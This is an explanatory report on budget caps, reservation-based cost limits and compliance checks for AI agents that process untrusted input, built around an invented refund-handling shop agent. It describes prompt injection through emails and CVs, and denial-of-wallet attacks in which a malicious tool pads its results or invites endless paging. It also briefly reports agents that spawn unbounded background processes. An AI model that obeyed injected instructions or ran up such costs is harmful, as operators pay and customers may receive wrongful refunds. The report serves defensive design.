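# Budget caps and compliance checks as limits on AI agents that read hostile input

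## How a reviewed agent works and where hostile text enters

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it reads text, requests an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to answer customer mail, search the web, edit code and handle payments. Much of what an agent reads comes from outside the company, and some outsiders write text to steer it. An agent that follows such text, or that gets stuck, can run up a large bill or take actions nobody asked for.

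Operators often put two controls on an agent. A budget cap limits the tokens, money, time or number of calls that one task may use. A compliance gate is a check that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. Ordinary code makes some of the gate's decisions, and in some systems a second language model, called the LLM reviewer, makes others. An action can satisfy one control and violate the other, because the cap limits how much the agent uses, while the gate checks whether the action is allowed.

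In this invented example, an online shop runs an agent that answers customer emails. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund and send a reply. A request is one customer email and every model call and tool call it triggers. The shop caps spending on model calls at $0.50 per request and refunds at $100 per order. An LLM reviewer costs $0.01 per review. The figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

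### One request through the loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model writes a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, reads that message and runs the tool.

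Suppose a customer emails a shop that her $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The runtime sends the model the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools and the email. The model proposes looking up the order. The runtime checks the proposal, runs the lookup, and sends the model the earlier input again with the proposal and the order record added. The model next proposes a $40 refund and then a reply to the customer, and the runtime handles each proposal the same way. The loop ends when the model responds without proposing a tool call.

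In Anthropic's five-step description of this loop, the step after the model's proposal is to run the tool. The operator has to add the check between the two, and can do so because the proposal exists as plain data before the tool runs.

### Tokens, and why old text costs money again

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words, and providers charge by the token. The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* tells developers that they always send the full conversational history. Some providers offer to store the history, which saves the developer work, but OpenAI notes in its documentation that it still bills all the earlier tokens in a stored chain as input.

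The kettle request might look like this, with invented token counts:

| Model call | New in the input | Input tokens | Output tokens | The model proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | instructions, tool descriptions, email | 4,000 | 100 | order lookup |
| 2 | first proposal, order record | 5,000 | 100 | $40 refund |
| 3 | second proposal, refund confirmation | 5,500 | 300 | reply to customer |
| 4 | third proposal, sending confirmation | 6,000 | 100 | nothing more |

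By the end, the conversation is about 6,000 tokens long, but the shop has paid for 20,500 tokens of input because the model processed the email four times and the order record three times.

Providers soften this with caching: they keep the processed form of text that they have seen recently and charge less to use it again. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one model call as

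C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number newly written to it, U the input that bypasses it, O the output, and each p the price per token. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 they list $0.11 per million tokens for cache reads, $2.75 for cache writes, $2.20 for uncached input and $11 for output, with a regional surcharge of 10% included. At those prices the kettle request costs about 5 cents without caching and about 2.5 cents with it. Two reviews, one of the refund and one of the reply, would cost almost as much as all the agent's own calls.

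Caching makes repeated text cheaper, but each call still includes it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the input tokens processed in an ordinary request. If the first input has P tokens and each step adds T more, N calls process N·P + N(N−1)/2·T tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With P at 4,000 and T at 750, four calls process the 20,500 tokens of the kettle request, and forty calls process 745,000, which is 36 times as many. In the long sessions that Park and colleagues examined, cache reads made up as much as 73% of the total cost, although a cached token costs only a tenth or a twentieth as much as a new one.

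The number of steps is also hard to know in advance. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models repair 500 real software faults, four times each. Even with no attacker, the most expensive run for a given model and fault cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the runs differed by a factor of 30. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, tending to guess too low. Software repair probably varies more than refunds do, but the shop still has reason to set its cap well above the 2.5 cents of a typical request.

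### Prompt injection

The model reads everything as one stream of tokens. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the developer's prompt p joined to the outside data d. Whoever writes d can put instructions in it. A prompt injection is text of this kind, which the model follows as if its user had written it. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. In the shop, a hostile line in the customer's email might claim that a manager has already authorised the refund. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this sort of social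 engineering and depend less on crude commands to ignore previous instructions.

Databases once had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed fragments of the database language SQL into a web form and the database executed them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before any outside input goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same solution does not work for prompt injection because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as an instruction or as content.

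Developers mark which parts of the input come from the operator, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect the model's internal processing. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each label's effect on a model's activations, using identical text under every label so that the classifiers could learn nothing else. When they then put text written in the style of a user under the tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text, because the style affected the activations more than the label did. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The correlation is strong, though the models in the study are at least a generation behind current ones.

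Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, derive a formal limit on how reliably a model's internal representation of a token can reveal whether the token came from a trusted or an untrusted source. When both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions never overlap, so any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. The distributions do overlap at the model's input, because a token has the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that they also overlap in the deeper layers, where the choice of action takes shape. Their theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee and does not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

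That rate has fallen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports from Anthropic's own documentation that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the preceding model. These are good results, but they don't rule out successful attacks. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and a determined customer can send as many emails as he likes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks that came in through tools and outside content. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI called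 prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Successful injections should therefore be uncommon for the shop, but it should still plan for them. David C recommends assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to all the agent's tools, and putting the main effort into safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. The theorem of Pant and colleagues does not rule out such safeguards, since it does not apply where a mechanism outside the model authorises the tool calls. Ordinary code that checks a refund against an order is one such mechanism. This exception less clearly covers an LLM reviewer that reads the same email, because the reviewer is also a language model.

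### A fault, an attack on the bill, an attack through an action

An agent can misbehave without an attacker. If the shop's order system times out, the agent may keep retrying the lookup and getting the same error. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep triggering model calls or tool calls without an effective limit. Their scanner reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the scanner could find only loops visible in the source code. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as the model's output contained another web search request, and added each exchange to the history. Only the model's output could end the loop. Agent frameworks commonly offer a maximum number of turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave it out,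 set it too high to matter, or attach it to a part of the program that the loop does not pass through.

Other failures come from denial-of-wallet attacks, which aim to make the victim pay for computation. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker controls an outside tool that the agent already uses. For the shop, this could be a courier's parcel-tracking service. The service returns a plausible answer in the correct format but adds a lot of padding, which every later model call processes again. The agent can still be trying to find the parcel, so a defence that looks for a hijacked goal may find nothing wrong.

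An attacker who wants a particular action, such as a refund he is not entitled to or a reply that contains another customer's address, needs only one tool call. At the prices above, the extra model call behind it costs less than a cent.

These causes can look alike from outside. Hou and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who trigger an existing loop with a crafted document or request, and the resulting log may be indistinguishable from that of an ordinary timeout. A control that counts tokens works without identifying the cause, but the shop's staff need to know it to decide whether to repair the order system or block the sender.

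### What the shop can trust, and where a limit can sit

Security designs for agents separate the parts an attacker can influence from the parts he cannot. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, treats outside content and the model that has read it as untrusted. The trusted side has a planner, which fixes the steps of the task before any outside content is read, and a runtime monitor, which allows or denies each tool call. The shop's agent has no such planner. It chooses each step as it goes, and Dongol's proofs do not cover agents of that type. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, is stricter, treating the agent as untrusted from the start, regardless of its safety training, and trusting a separate program that validates and executes actions. The difference hardly matters for the shop, because every request there begins with a stranger's email.

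The shop therefore trusts its runtime, its written rules and its order records, but not emails, tool results, or anything the agent proposes after reading them. Because the agent also sees order records as tool results, the shop trusts only the amount paid and the refunds already made, and only when the runtime fetches them directly from the database. It does not trust the agent's account of those facts or a delivery note that the customer typed into the order form. The LLM reviewer is harder to classify because the shop writes its instructions, but whatever it reads of the email may also influence it. Fokou also lists attempts to exhaust the validating layer among possible attacks.

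David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would take the refund tool away from any agent that reads customer mail. The shop cannot do that, because its agent's job is to refund strangers who write in. Even if the agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, the shop would still need to check refund requests, since a customer can lie about a broken kettle without injecting any instructions.

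The runtime can apply limits before a model call, before a tool call, and after a tool returns its result. Before a model call, it can check the size and price of the input and decline to send it. Before a tool call, it can compare the proposed call with the rules and the records. After a tool returns, it can shorten an overlong result before adding it to the model's input. The check before a tool call is possible only for tools that the shop runs itself. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where the model can search several times before the shop's runtime receives any result.

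The third point is the account the shop uses to pay its model provider, or the one it uses to pay refunds. A limit there applies to the total across all requests, so it can catch a thousand small losses that no single request would reveal. But it applies to the kettle customer as well as the attacker, so both have to wait once the limit is reached.

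## What a budget cap is and what it guarantees

A budget cap is a limit on consumption that the runtime enforces by refusing further calls. To define one, an operator has to choose what the runtime counts, the scope over which it adds up the total, when it compares that total with the limit, and who can raise the limit. The shop's cap of $0.50 per request specifies only what is counted (dollars) and the scope (a single request). Whether a request can cost more than $0.50 depends on when the runtime checks the total and who can raise the limit.

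### What to count and over what scope

Calls are the easiest thing to count, but their prices differ widely because the input grows with every call. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran the same retry loop under the step or turn limits of three frameworks and compared the bills with a cap of $0.0054. With an Anthropic model, spending was as high as 1,395% of the cap. Khan included these limits because developers use them as spending caps, although they weren't designed to count dollars.

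A cap on tokens tracks spending more closely but counts all tokens equally. At the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices quoted earlier, an output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token, and a token read from the cache costs far less than either. A cap in money weights them correctly, provided that the runtime's price list matches the provider's. A time limit helps when a tool hangs, because a hanging tool uses no tokens and so won't trigger a token cap, but a fast loop can spend a lot in a minute. Operators can combine these limits. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a guidance page for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends a separate limit on tool calls, because each call can carry its own fee in addition to the charge for the tokens in its result.

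A cap on a narrow scope, such as a single call, does not limit the total over a wider one. If each call may cost $0.05, a hundred calls may cost $5. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with an agent that tests software for security holes. A scan that normally finished within an hour once ran for six hours because the developers had let one tool keep investigating without a limit. The system now allows its database-attack tool 30 minutes per call, all tools together 60 minutes per session, and the planning model 50 turns.

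A cap with a wide scope has the opposite weakness. The usual one is a monthly limit on a team or on an API key, the credential with which a program identifies itself to the model provider. In an article on its cost-control system TokenOps, Microsoft argues that such a limit cannot stop a runaway, because nobody knows the total until the run that overspent has finished. This is true of limits that depend on delayed billing data. A program that counts every call as it happens can enforce a monthly limit in real time, but it still stops a runaway very late. If the shop has $1,000 left for the month, one looping request at 5 cents a call can make 20,000 calls before the limit takes effect. Either way, the shop also needs a limit per request. AWS recommends limits per cycle of the loop, per task and per day, all checked before the agent's next step.

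### Who can raise the limit

AWS also advises operators to enforce the limits outside the agent's own loop, so that hostile text cannot make the agent ignore them. Once the TokenOps runtime halts a run, it blocks every later call in that run until an operator resumes it.

A program can also get round a cap by creating a second budget. In Khan's software, any code that can call the budget-creating function can do this, so Khan restricts the function to a short list of approved files. The shop has to watch for the same weakness if its agent can start sub-agents, other agents that each handle part of a task. If every sub-agent starts with its own $0.50, the agent can raise its limit by delegating.

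### Rate limits, alerts and instructions

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent uses a resource. Suppose the shop allows ten model calls a minute and each costs $0.048. A stuck agent running at this limit spends $28.80 an hour, or $691 a day. A daily cap also refills, so it differs from a rate limit partly in scale, but the two suit different problems. AWS recommends slowing agents down when overall traffic is high and cutting them off when a single session gets out of control.

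A billing alert notifies a person that spending has passed a set level but leaves the agent running. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards calls to many model providers and tracks their cost, lets an operator set both an alert and a cap for a team. It sends an email when spending passes the soft budget and blocks further calls when spending passes the maximum budget.

An operator can also write the budget into the prompt, for example by telling the model to work for no more than an hour. Noumi and colleagues write that "a prompt is a request, not a control". The model's output varies from run to run, the instruction can drop out of its context in a long session, and hostile input can contradict it. Telling the model how much money remains may still help it plan, but only the runtime can guarantee the limit.

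### Reserving the cost before the call

Suppose a request has used $0.46 of its $0.50. The next call has 6,000 input tokens at an assumed price of $3 per million. The runtime has set an output limit of 2,000 tokens, at which the provider stops the model, and output costs $15 per million. The most this call can cost is

6,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.018 + $0.030 = $0.048.

Suppose a request has used $0.46 of its $0.50 cap and its next call could cost up to $0.048. A runtime that checks only past spending sends the call because $0.46 is below the cap, so the request can end at $0.508. A runtime that uses reservation refuses the call because it could cost more than the $0.04 that remains.

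Here the difference is less than a cent. In general, when an agent makes one call at a time, a check of past spending allows an overshoot of up to the cost of one call. The shop could accept that as long as calls stay small. But a call with 500,000 input tokens costs $1.50 before the model writes any output, and the check would still allow that call on a request that had used only $0.46.

Reservation works as follows:

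1. The runtime estimates the largest number of input tokens for which the provider could charge, and multiplies it by the input price.
2. It adds the output limit multiplied by the output price. The sum is the reservation.
3. If the reservation exceeds what remains of the budget, the runtime refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the reservation.
4. It sends the call, with the output limit attached.
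5. When the response arrives, the runtime works out the actual cost from the token counts that the provider reports, and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. This last step is called settlement.

If the same call comes earlier, when the request has spent only $0.40, the runtime reserves $0.048 of the remaining $0.10. That leaves $0.052 for anything else that happens before the call finishes. The model writes 300 tokens, so the call costs $0.0225. The runtime returns the unused $0.0255, and $0.0775 remains.

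Let B be the cap, rᵢ the reservation for call i and cᵢ its true cost. The runtime admits a call only if its reservation fits within the remaining budget, so the costs of finished calls and the reservations of open calls never add up to more than B. If cᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every call, and settlement never returns more than rᵢ − cᵢ, total spending cannot exceed B.

To keep this guarantee, the runtime refuses some calls that would have fitted within the budget. The refused call in the example might have cost only $0.0225, which is less than the remaining $0.04. Lowering the output limit can avoid some refusals. Paying for the input leaves $0.022, enough for 1,466 output tokens, and TokenOps can shorten a call in this way before it resorts to halting the run. The model may then stop before it has finished its answer.

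Settlement is harder when something fails halfway. If a call fails, Khan's software keeps the whole reservation, which is safe because the provider may have charged for the call. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) addresses crashes of the runtime itself. Its runtime, for agents that keep working across many tasks, records each outside operation before starting it. If the runtime restarts and finds an operation with no recorded outcome, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat the operation. A cautious runtime would treat reservations the same way, keeping each one until somebody has compared it with the provider's bill.

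In Agent libOS, the budget check is one of six conditions that must all hold before an operation runs: the process is live, the process has permission for the resource, the operation falls within the current task's limits, a policy or a person approves it, enough budget remains, and the operation goes through one of the runtime's own typed functions. Zhang writes that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures", so a process with budget left still cannot use a resource it lacks permission for.

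### A cap that checks past spending

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a cap on a session, which this report calls a request. An operator can limit the number of model calls in a session, the money it may spend, or both. After each successful call, LiteLLM adds the call's cost to the session's total. Before the next call, it checks the total and rejects the call with an error if the total exceeds the limit. The documentation's example error shows a current spend of $5.0032 against a limit of $5.00, a small excess because the last call was cheap.

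Khan compared checking spending after each call with reserving budget before it. A retry loop exceeded a $0.02 cap in all 30 runs behind a LiteLLM gateway that checked after each call, and in all 30 runs with a similar check inside the agent program. It exceeded the cap in none of 30 runs with Khan's software, which reserves budget before the call. The runs used the model's most deterministic setting, so the repetitions were nearly identical and each set of 30 counts as little more than one observation. Another 160 runs of Khan's software with varying randomness produced no overshoot and no wrongful refusal.

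LiteLLM tracks a session by an identifier the caller sends with each call. An operator can make LiteLLM reject calls that lack one, but a program that sends a new identifier gets a new budget. This matters for the shop only if the agent or a tool can influence the identifier, so the runtime should set it. Microsoft's comparison of cost tools lists LiteLLM as limiting spending by request, project or user. This omits the session cap, which covers all the calls made for one request if they carry the same identifier.

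The totals also expire, after one hour by default, so an agent that waits longer than that for a warehouse to answer would resume with its full budget. Operators can lengthen the period, and should set it longer than any request can last.

A cap also requires a stored record of past spending. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway reads this record from a database, and if an operator sets a global budget without connecting one, LiteLLM skips the check and keeps serving calls past the limit. It logs only one warning, at startup, so the operator could easily believe the cap is in force.

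### Several agents on one budget

Suppose the shop's agent starts ten sub-agents to search the records of ten couriers, and $0.05 of the budget remains. All ten check the budget at the same moment. Each is about to make a call that costs at most $0.048, which fits within the $0.05, so all ten go ahead. Together they can spend $0.48, which is $0.43 more than was left, and bring the request's total to $0.93.

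Each of these sub-agents compared the maximum cost of its call with the remaining budget, but the check failed because the others could read the same balance before any of them had deducted from it. Programmers can prevent this with a lock, which makes the other sub-agents wait until one has finished both the comparison and the deduction. The first sub-agent then reserves $0.048, which leaves $0.002, and the runtime refuses the other nine calls.

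Khan tested this with three sub-agents that shared a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the locked version reserved 31 for each. Without a lock, all three sub-agents passed the check and together spent 69 units in each of 30 runs. None of the 30 runs with a lock exceeded the cap. These repetitions were nearly identical too, and Khan wrote the faulty program for the test, so the results show how the fault works but not how often it happens. The unlocked program overshoots whenever the three calls together cost more than the cap. With a cap of 100 units, it would have stayed within budget and given its developer no reason to suspect a fault.

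The locked version admitted only one of the three sub-agents, because two reservations of 31 units do not fit into 60, although two actual calls would have used only 46. Khan also tried dividing the budget in advance, which removes the need for a shared balance. With 60 units, each sub-agent received 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could make a call. With 100 units, each received 33, and all three finished, using 69 in total. Dividing the budget is safe, but one sub-agent can't use another's leftover units unless the runtime collects and redistributes them.

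Khan's software is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that uses a value after giving it away, so a program that hands the same budget to two sub-agents does not compile. This protects against forgetting the lock, which is useful in a large program, but it does not make the cap tighter. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate worked just as well.

A lock inside one program can't enforce a shared budget when sub-agents run as separate processes, possibly on separate machines. Microsoft had this problem with a research agent and a summarising agent that shared a $2 budget. Each process kept its own total, starting at zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft moved the total into a shared ledger. Reading that ledger before every call requires a network request, so by default TokenOps saves time by reading a local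 copy and updating the shared total just after the call. For a short time, two processes can again act on the same outdated balance. An operator who needs the strict guarantee has to choose the slower setting.

Agents that share a budget may also use it unevenly. In one of Khan's trials, four sub-agents drew on a $0.05 budget, first come, first served. They spent $0.04 in total and stayed within the cap, but one made eleven calls and another only two.

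### When a call costs more than its reservation

The guarantee holds only if no call costs more than the amount reserved for it. The runtime can ensure this only if its estimates are high enough and the provider keeps to the output limit.

For some providers, Khan's software uses the length of the input in bytes as an upper bound on the number of tokens, since a token normally covers at least one byte. For Anthropic's models, it applies a safety factor of 2, because complicated tool descriptions produced up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the unadjusted estimate. A runtime can also reserve too little if it uses the ordinary input price and the provider caches the input. At the prices quoted earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, writing a token to the cache costs 25% more than processing it without the cache.

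High estimates can leave part of the budget unspent. Khan puts the usual over-reservation at 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls the mean was 6.2 and the median 2.5, because a minority of calls with very high reservations pulled up the mean. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, the software completed 22 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending $0.0404. About a fifth of the money went unused because the next reservation did not fit. An estimator that learns from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought it close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The shop could accept that delay more easily when answering email than in a live chat.

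Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can break the guarantee. Providers bill for these steps even when they do not return them. Khan reports that the hidden tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. If the output limit does not cover them, the runtime reserves too little. In the worked example, 10,000 hidden tokens at $15 per million would add $0.15 to a call for which the runtime had reserved $0.048.

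Some providers offer a separate limit on reasoning, and Khan recommends setting it and adding it to the reservation. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation at the same price. On such models, Khan observed reservations 12 to 40 times the actual cost. The guarantee depends on whether the output limit includes hidden reasoning, so the operator has to check this for each model.

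Settlement adds another risk because the runtime relies on the provider's own usage report when it returns unused reserved money. Khan cites four fault reports in which the usage figure was missing or wrong, and simulates the effect of underreporting. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 simulated sessions exceeded the cap, and the average excess was about 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded it, by an average of 138%. Checking the totals against the real bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. A runtime that never returned any part of a reservation would not depend on these reports, but with reservations several times the actual cost, it would exhaust most budgets early.

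### Overruns on record

In June 2026, Khan also published a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns in 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026. The reports come from GitHub, where developers publish code and discuss faults. Khan included projects that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered some budget setting or already had a report of runaway costs. Khan kept 110 of 167 candidate reports: the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases.

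A second person then labelled the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests, without seeing Khan's labels. The two raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They did not score the separate division into 63, 28, 14 and 5, so the kappa supports the figure of 63 only indirectly. They agreed much less on the causes, with a kappa of 0.44. Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's classification, with 27 of the 110 reports, and 11 reports involve agents that delegate to other agents.

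The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed frameworks, but not how common they are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems, and nobody knows how many requests ran without trouble. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found relevant reports in 12. Only one person coded those reports, often from just the title and first comment. Hou and colleagues did measure a rate, finding unbounded loops in under 1% of the projects they scanned, but they counted faults in source code and did not measure bills.

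The losses users reported vary greatly. One person reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, which dominates the catalogue's total. A user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days. Khan found that developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but by then at least one user had already paid.

### How high to set the cap

A cap should stop runs that are unlikely to finish at a reasonable cost without also stopping many that would have finished within it. Noumi and colleagues derive a rule for tasks with heavy-tailed lengths, meaning most runs are short but very long ones are common enough to matter. They apply it to the running time of security tools, and the same mathematics works for spending.

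Let X be the amount that a run would consume if nothing stopped it, and x_m the smallest amount that any run consumes. Noumi and colleagues assume that X follows a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (x_m/x)^α for x ≥ x_m

The number α describes how quickly long runs become rare. Each time x doubles, the share of runs still unfinished shrinks by a factor of 2^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the average consumption without a cap is infinite.

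Let β be the cap, v the value of a finished run, and c the cost of each unit consumed. A run that reaches the cap costs money and brings in nothing. The expected net value of a run is then

U(β) = v · P(X ≤ β) − c · E[min(X, β)]

where E[min(X, β)] is the average consumption under the cap.

Raising the cap slightly makes a difference only to runs that are still going at β, and their share is (x_m/β)^α. For such a run, the probability of finishing within the next small unit of consumption is α/β per unit. The expected gain per unit is therefore αv/β, and the cost is c. This gives the derivative

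U′(β) = (x_m/β)^α · (αv/β − c)

which is positive as long as β is below αv/c and negative above it. The best cap is

β* = αv/c.

The formula implies that a heavier tail calls for a lower cap, which may seem odd at first. This is because under a Pareto distribution, the longer a run has gone on, the less likely it is to finish soon, and a heavier tail makes this effect stronger. The smallest run x_m does not appear in the result, but it does affect whether the task is worth starting. If U(β*) is negative, no cap makes the task worthwhile.

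If the shop measures consumption in dollars, c is 1. Suppose that every request costs at least 1.5 cents, that α, estimated from the logs, is 1.25, and that a finished request saves the shop $0.40 of an employee's time. The best cap is then 1.25 × $0.40 = $0.50. This cap cuts off about 1.2% of requests. The average request costs about 5 cents, and the shop gains about 34.5 cents per request after paying for the model.

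| Cap | Requests cut off | Average cost | Net value per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 22% | 3.1 cents | 28.1 cents |
| $0.50 | 1.2% | 5.0 cents | 34.5 cents |
| $5.00 | 0.07% | 6.1 cents | 33.9 cents |

A cap ten times too low costs the shop 6.4 cents per request, compared with only 0.6 cents for a cap ten times too high. Noumi and colleagues find the same asymmetry in their setting, where a finished run is worth 60 minutes of running time and their 30-minute cap is optimal if α is 0.5. They conclude that an operator who is unsure of α should err toward a higher cap. Their figures are predictions of the model, and they note that operators have to estimate α separately for each tool. That is difficult where a cap already exists, because the log doesn't show how long the runs that reached it would have taken.

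The model also assumes that every run would eventually finish. An agent stuck in an endless loop never finishes, and the more often that happens, the lower the best cap becomes. The advice to err on the high side holds only if long runs are accidental. If someone can write emails that make every request reach the cap, each request costs the shop $5.00 under the highest cap in the table and $0.50 under the middle one.

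## When an attacker drives up the spending

A denial-of-wallet attack can work wherever the victim pays by use and a stranger can trigger that use cheaply. Zhang and colleagues trace the attack's formal definition to Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), who wrote about serverless computing, a cloud service in which customers pay each time a program runs. An AI agent has the same weakness because its operator pays for every token.

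### Flooding, faults and denial of wallet

Flooding a server with more traffic than it can handle makes it slow or unreachable for everyone else. A denial-of-wallet attack drives up the bill, though the service may keep working perfectly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, classes both as unbounded consumption, its term for applications that let people use a model without adequate limits. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes denial of wallet as involving a high volume of operations, but an attacker doesn't need many requests if he can make a single one expensive.

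A cap of $0.50 per request stops a single email that keeps the agent working for hundreds of calls. It doesn't stop an attacker who sends a thousand ordinary emails, which cost the shop $25 at 2.5 cents each, because none of them reaches the cap. If the attacker combines the two methods and each of the thousand emails reaches the cap, the shop pays $500. The shop therefore also needs a limit per sender or for the whole account.

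Flooding and denial of wallet overlap when an operator runs the model on its own hardware. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool that draws agents into long chains of calls. Their attack filled 35 to 74% of the key-value cache, the memory on the graphics processor that holds the processed conversation. This leaves less room for other users' requests.

A fault can produce the same bill without an attacker. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes failed tool calls that make the runtime send the whole history again, so the token count climbs with each failure. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. A token cap may not count what such a process uses, because the process runs outside the agent's loop.

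Some faults are easy to recognise. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports agents that kept trying to read a nonexistent file. Iteration limits were too coarse to catch this, so the developers added a check that compares each call's tool name and arguments with the 20 most recent calls. The check detects a loop within three repetitions. If the agent continues after a warning, the check pauses it and asks the user.

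An attacker can easily avoid exact repetition, sometimes without trying. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent searches for a report, and the search tool returns "200 partial matches" and suggests continuing on page 2. Each call has a new page number, so a check for identical calls finds nothing. A legitimate search through a long list of results would look much the same.

### How the bill grows

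The formula given earlier for an ordinary request, with a first input of P tokens and T more at each step, also describes the attack. Call number i has P + (i − 1)·T input tokens, so N calls add up to

N·P + (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1))·T = N·P + N(N−1)/2·T

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls process 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens. Forty calls process 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000 tokens, about 13 times as many for four times the calls. Forty calls is within the range that common software allows. The three agent systems compared in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) had limits of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps.

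An attacker who controls a tool chooses T and can influence N by making another call seem useful. Doubling T doubles the second term of the formula, while doubling N roughly quadruples it. In the forty-call example, the tool sends 39,000 tokens in total, but the operator pays for 780,000 because the model processes each one 20 times on average.

At the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices quoted earlier, the 860,000 input tokens cost about $1.89 without caching. With ideal caching they cost about $0.20, because most of them are cheaper cache reads. Real savings vary between providers. Zhang and colleagues measured that caching halved the total cost at Mistral but reduced it by only 0.9% at Groq, where 2% of the input came from the cache.

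### What the attacks cost in tests

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six model families, several of them now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. Each attack session began with a message of 2 to 10 tokens, and a tool the researchers controlled supplied the results. They tested six kinds of attack. Four enlarge the input that the runtime keeps, one enlarges the model's output, and one increases the number of calls.

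In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio makes the session look worse than it was, because the opening message was tiny and the first input was probably much shorter than the 4,000 tokens of the kettle request. Any long conversation also has a ratio well above 1, and ordinary tasks reached up to 209.

Dollar costs are easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues could calculate them for 78 sessions, some of which came from a slightly larger set of 256. They used list prices without cache discounts.

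| Sessions | Number | Mean cost | Highest cost | Above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |
| Attacks that enlarge the input | 63 | $0.86 | $3.40 | 48 |
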